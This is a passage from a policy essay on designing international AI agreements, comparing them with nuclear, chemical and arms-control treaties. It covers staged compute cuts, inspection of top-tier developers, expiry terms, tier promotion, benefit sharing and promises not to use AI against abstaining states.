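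| Two tiers, with exporters withholding chips worth 1 from states that stay out | $4d > 3 - 1$ | Above 0.5 |

The second row probably describes most countries. A state that was never going to build advanced AI, and has no rival that might, loses nothing extra when others continue. It would do better under tiers that offer 4 than under a ban that offers 1. Many NPT members, which never wanted a bomb, were in a similar position. The fourth row is more worrying, because a state that joins under threat of losing chips has not accepted that the terms are fair and may refuse later requirements.

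Whether rivals cheat (the first row) depends partly on the agreement's design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two powers and suggests choosing the agreement that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Under an agreement that only monitors chips, either power could suddenly restart, but it would gain little by going first if the other could restart just as fast.

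Timing also affects $d$. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could each promise now that whoever reached superintelligence first would share its benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that deal. A small state has no chance of winning, so it can't offer the same promise in return. It needs enforceable terms, or early delivery, even more than China does.

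### Staged duties for everyone

Under the CWC, states with unequal stockpiles reached the same position by each cutting its stockpile by percentages, and members of an AI agreement could cut their unmonitored computing power in the same way. Scher and colleagues also favour a staged approach, starting with transparency measures that governments might accept before they would accept a halt.

The slow pace of chemical disarmament is a discouraging precedent. The United States took 26 years to destroy its stockpile, and even the ten years that the CWC allowed would be far too long for AI. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 60,000-fold in that time. Each stage would therefore have to last months. Chips are also easier to bring back into use than burned nerve gas. The leading states would keep their advantage until the final stage,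 and the others would have to trust that it would come.

### Inspecting those allowed to continue

The NPT's reason for not inspecting the five, that their power stations would reveal little, would not apply to AI. If the fear is that a developer will lose control of a system or have it stolen, this is most likely to happen at a company in the top tier. Unlike inspecting the five under the NPT, inspecting the permitted class would therefore make everyone safer as well as making the rules fairer.

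Under the START I treaty, the United States and Russia accepted invasive monitoring because it applied equally to both. Each could keep inspectors at certain sites in the other country around the clock, as Wasil and colleagues describe, and those inspectors checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning that great powers have not submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's is therefore a little too strong.

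The stronger objection is that inspections could expose secrets. Counting shells doesn't make them less effective, but a state that lists its cyber weapons shows its rivals which vulnerabilities to fix. AI inspectors might see a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and a single inspector could steal a dangerous model and release it publicly. Limiting inspections to chips and electricity use would reduce that risk, but inspectors would learn less about what the chips were doing.

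### Expiry dates

The promises the five nuclear-weapon states made when the NPT came up for renewal in 1995 are an argument for giving an AI agreement an expiry date. Finke compares the exit terms of START, the NPT, the BWC and several other agreements, and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year term for a limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

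He acknowledges that if the limit had a fixed end date, companies that expected it to end could spend the time preparing for a burst of development, and everyone with an interest in the decision would know exactly when to lobby. Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough to make superintelligence safe. They would instead base the decision to end the limit on evidence, such as a record of solving safety problems over several years.

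A variation on both plans would give the excluded states more leverage than they had in 1995. An AI agreement could let the top tier's permission expire while keeping every other limit in force. The top-tier states would then need the others' votes to keep their privilege, and the others could refuse without setting off a race. But the top-tier states might not sign, or might leave before the vote.

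### A way up

Under the NPT, India could not have become a recognised nuclear-weapon state however well it behaved. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an AI scheme that avoids this defect by basing a country's tier on its conduct, as Belfield's plan also would. An international body would certify countries that met minimum standards for advanced AI, and certified countries could refuse to export specialised chips to the rest.

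An agreement that lets countries move up a tier puts dangerous capability in more hands with every promotion. If many countries qualify, the tier restrains very little, and if few do, the chance of promotion is mostly theoretical. Exporters may also favour friendly countries, as nuclear suppliers did with India. Published criteria would help. A way to demote countries would also help, but it is hard to see who could withhold chips from the countries that make them.

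### Sharing the benefits

Benefit sharing means helping other countries get access to what AI produces. A UN advisory body, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called for it, according to GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Weapons treaties have long used the same idea, and both the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by offering help with peaceful technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects benefit sharing to appeal to states far from the AI frontier, and perhaps also to leading states that want more customers. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) finds that no systematic mechanism for it exists yet and warns that billions of people could miss out.

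An AI agreement could avoid the vagueness of the NPT's Article IV by promising a specific amount of computing time by a specific date. It could also provide some of that computing time in advance, which lowered the required $d$ in the joining example.

Deciding what to share is harder. Giving a country chips or model weights makes it independent, but also spreads the capability the agreement exists to contain. Letting it use a model that runs on someone else's computers is safer, but leaves it dependent on a provider that can cut it off in a dispute.

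### Promising not to use AI against states that abstain

A state that gives up advanced AI may fear that others will use theirs against it, as non-nuclear states feared nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They focus mainly on rivals that might start a war to stop the United States from getting such AI, but a small state that had given up advanced AI would have the same doubts about the promise.

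A public promise works because breaking it would be embarrassing or damaging. Patell and Guest see two reasons why that might fail. If AI gave one country overwhelming power, consequences that look serious today could become trivial to it. And the leaders who made the promise might change their minds, or lose office to people who never meant to keep it. Negative security assurances have the second problem, but the first is milder for them because the other nuclear powers could still retaliate. An AI promise would also be easier to break in secret, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack might never prove who was responsible, whereas everyone would notice a nuclear explosion.

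Patell and Guest still think a moderately believable promise might be enough to keep other governments from extreme measures, because those governments do not know whether AI can bring such dominance or whether the United States would want to exploit it. Klyman and Piliero point to narrower pledges about behaviour, such as the one Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. A ban on particular acts can hold up better than a ban on possession as technology changes.

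The promise would limit its maker's freedom of action, and a state that relied on it would have no comparable systems of its own if the promise proved false. If few states believed it, more of them would build their own systems, which the promise was supposed to discourage. Negotiators would also have to define abstaining. An exception for states associated with another AI power, like the one in most of the nuclear assurances, could cover almost any country whose army used an American or Chinese model.
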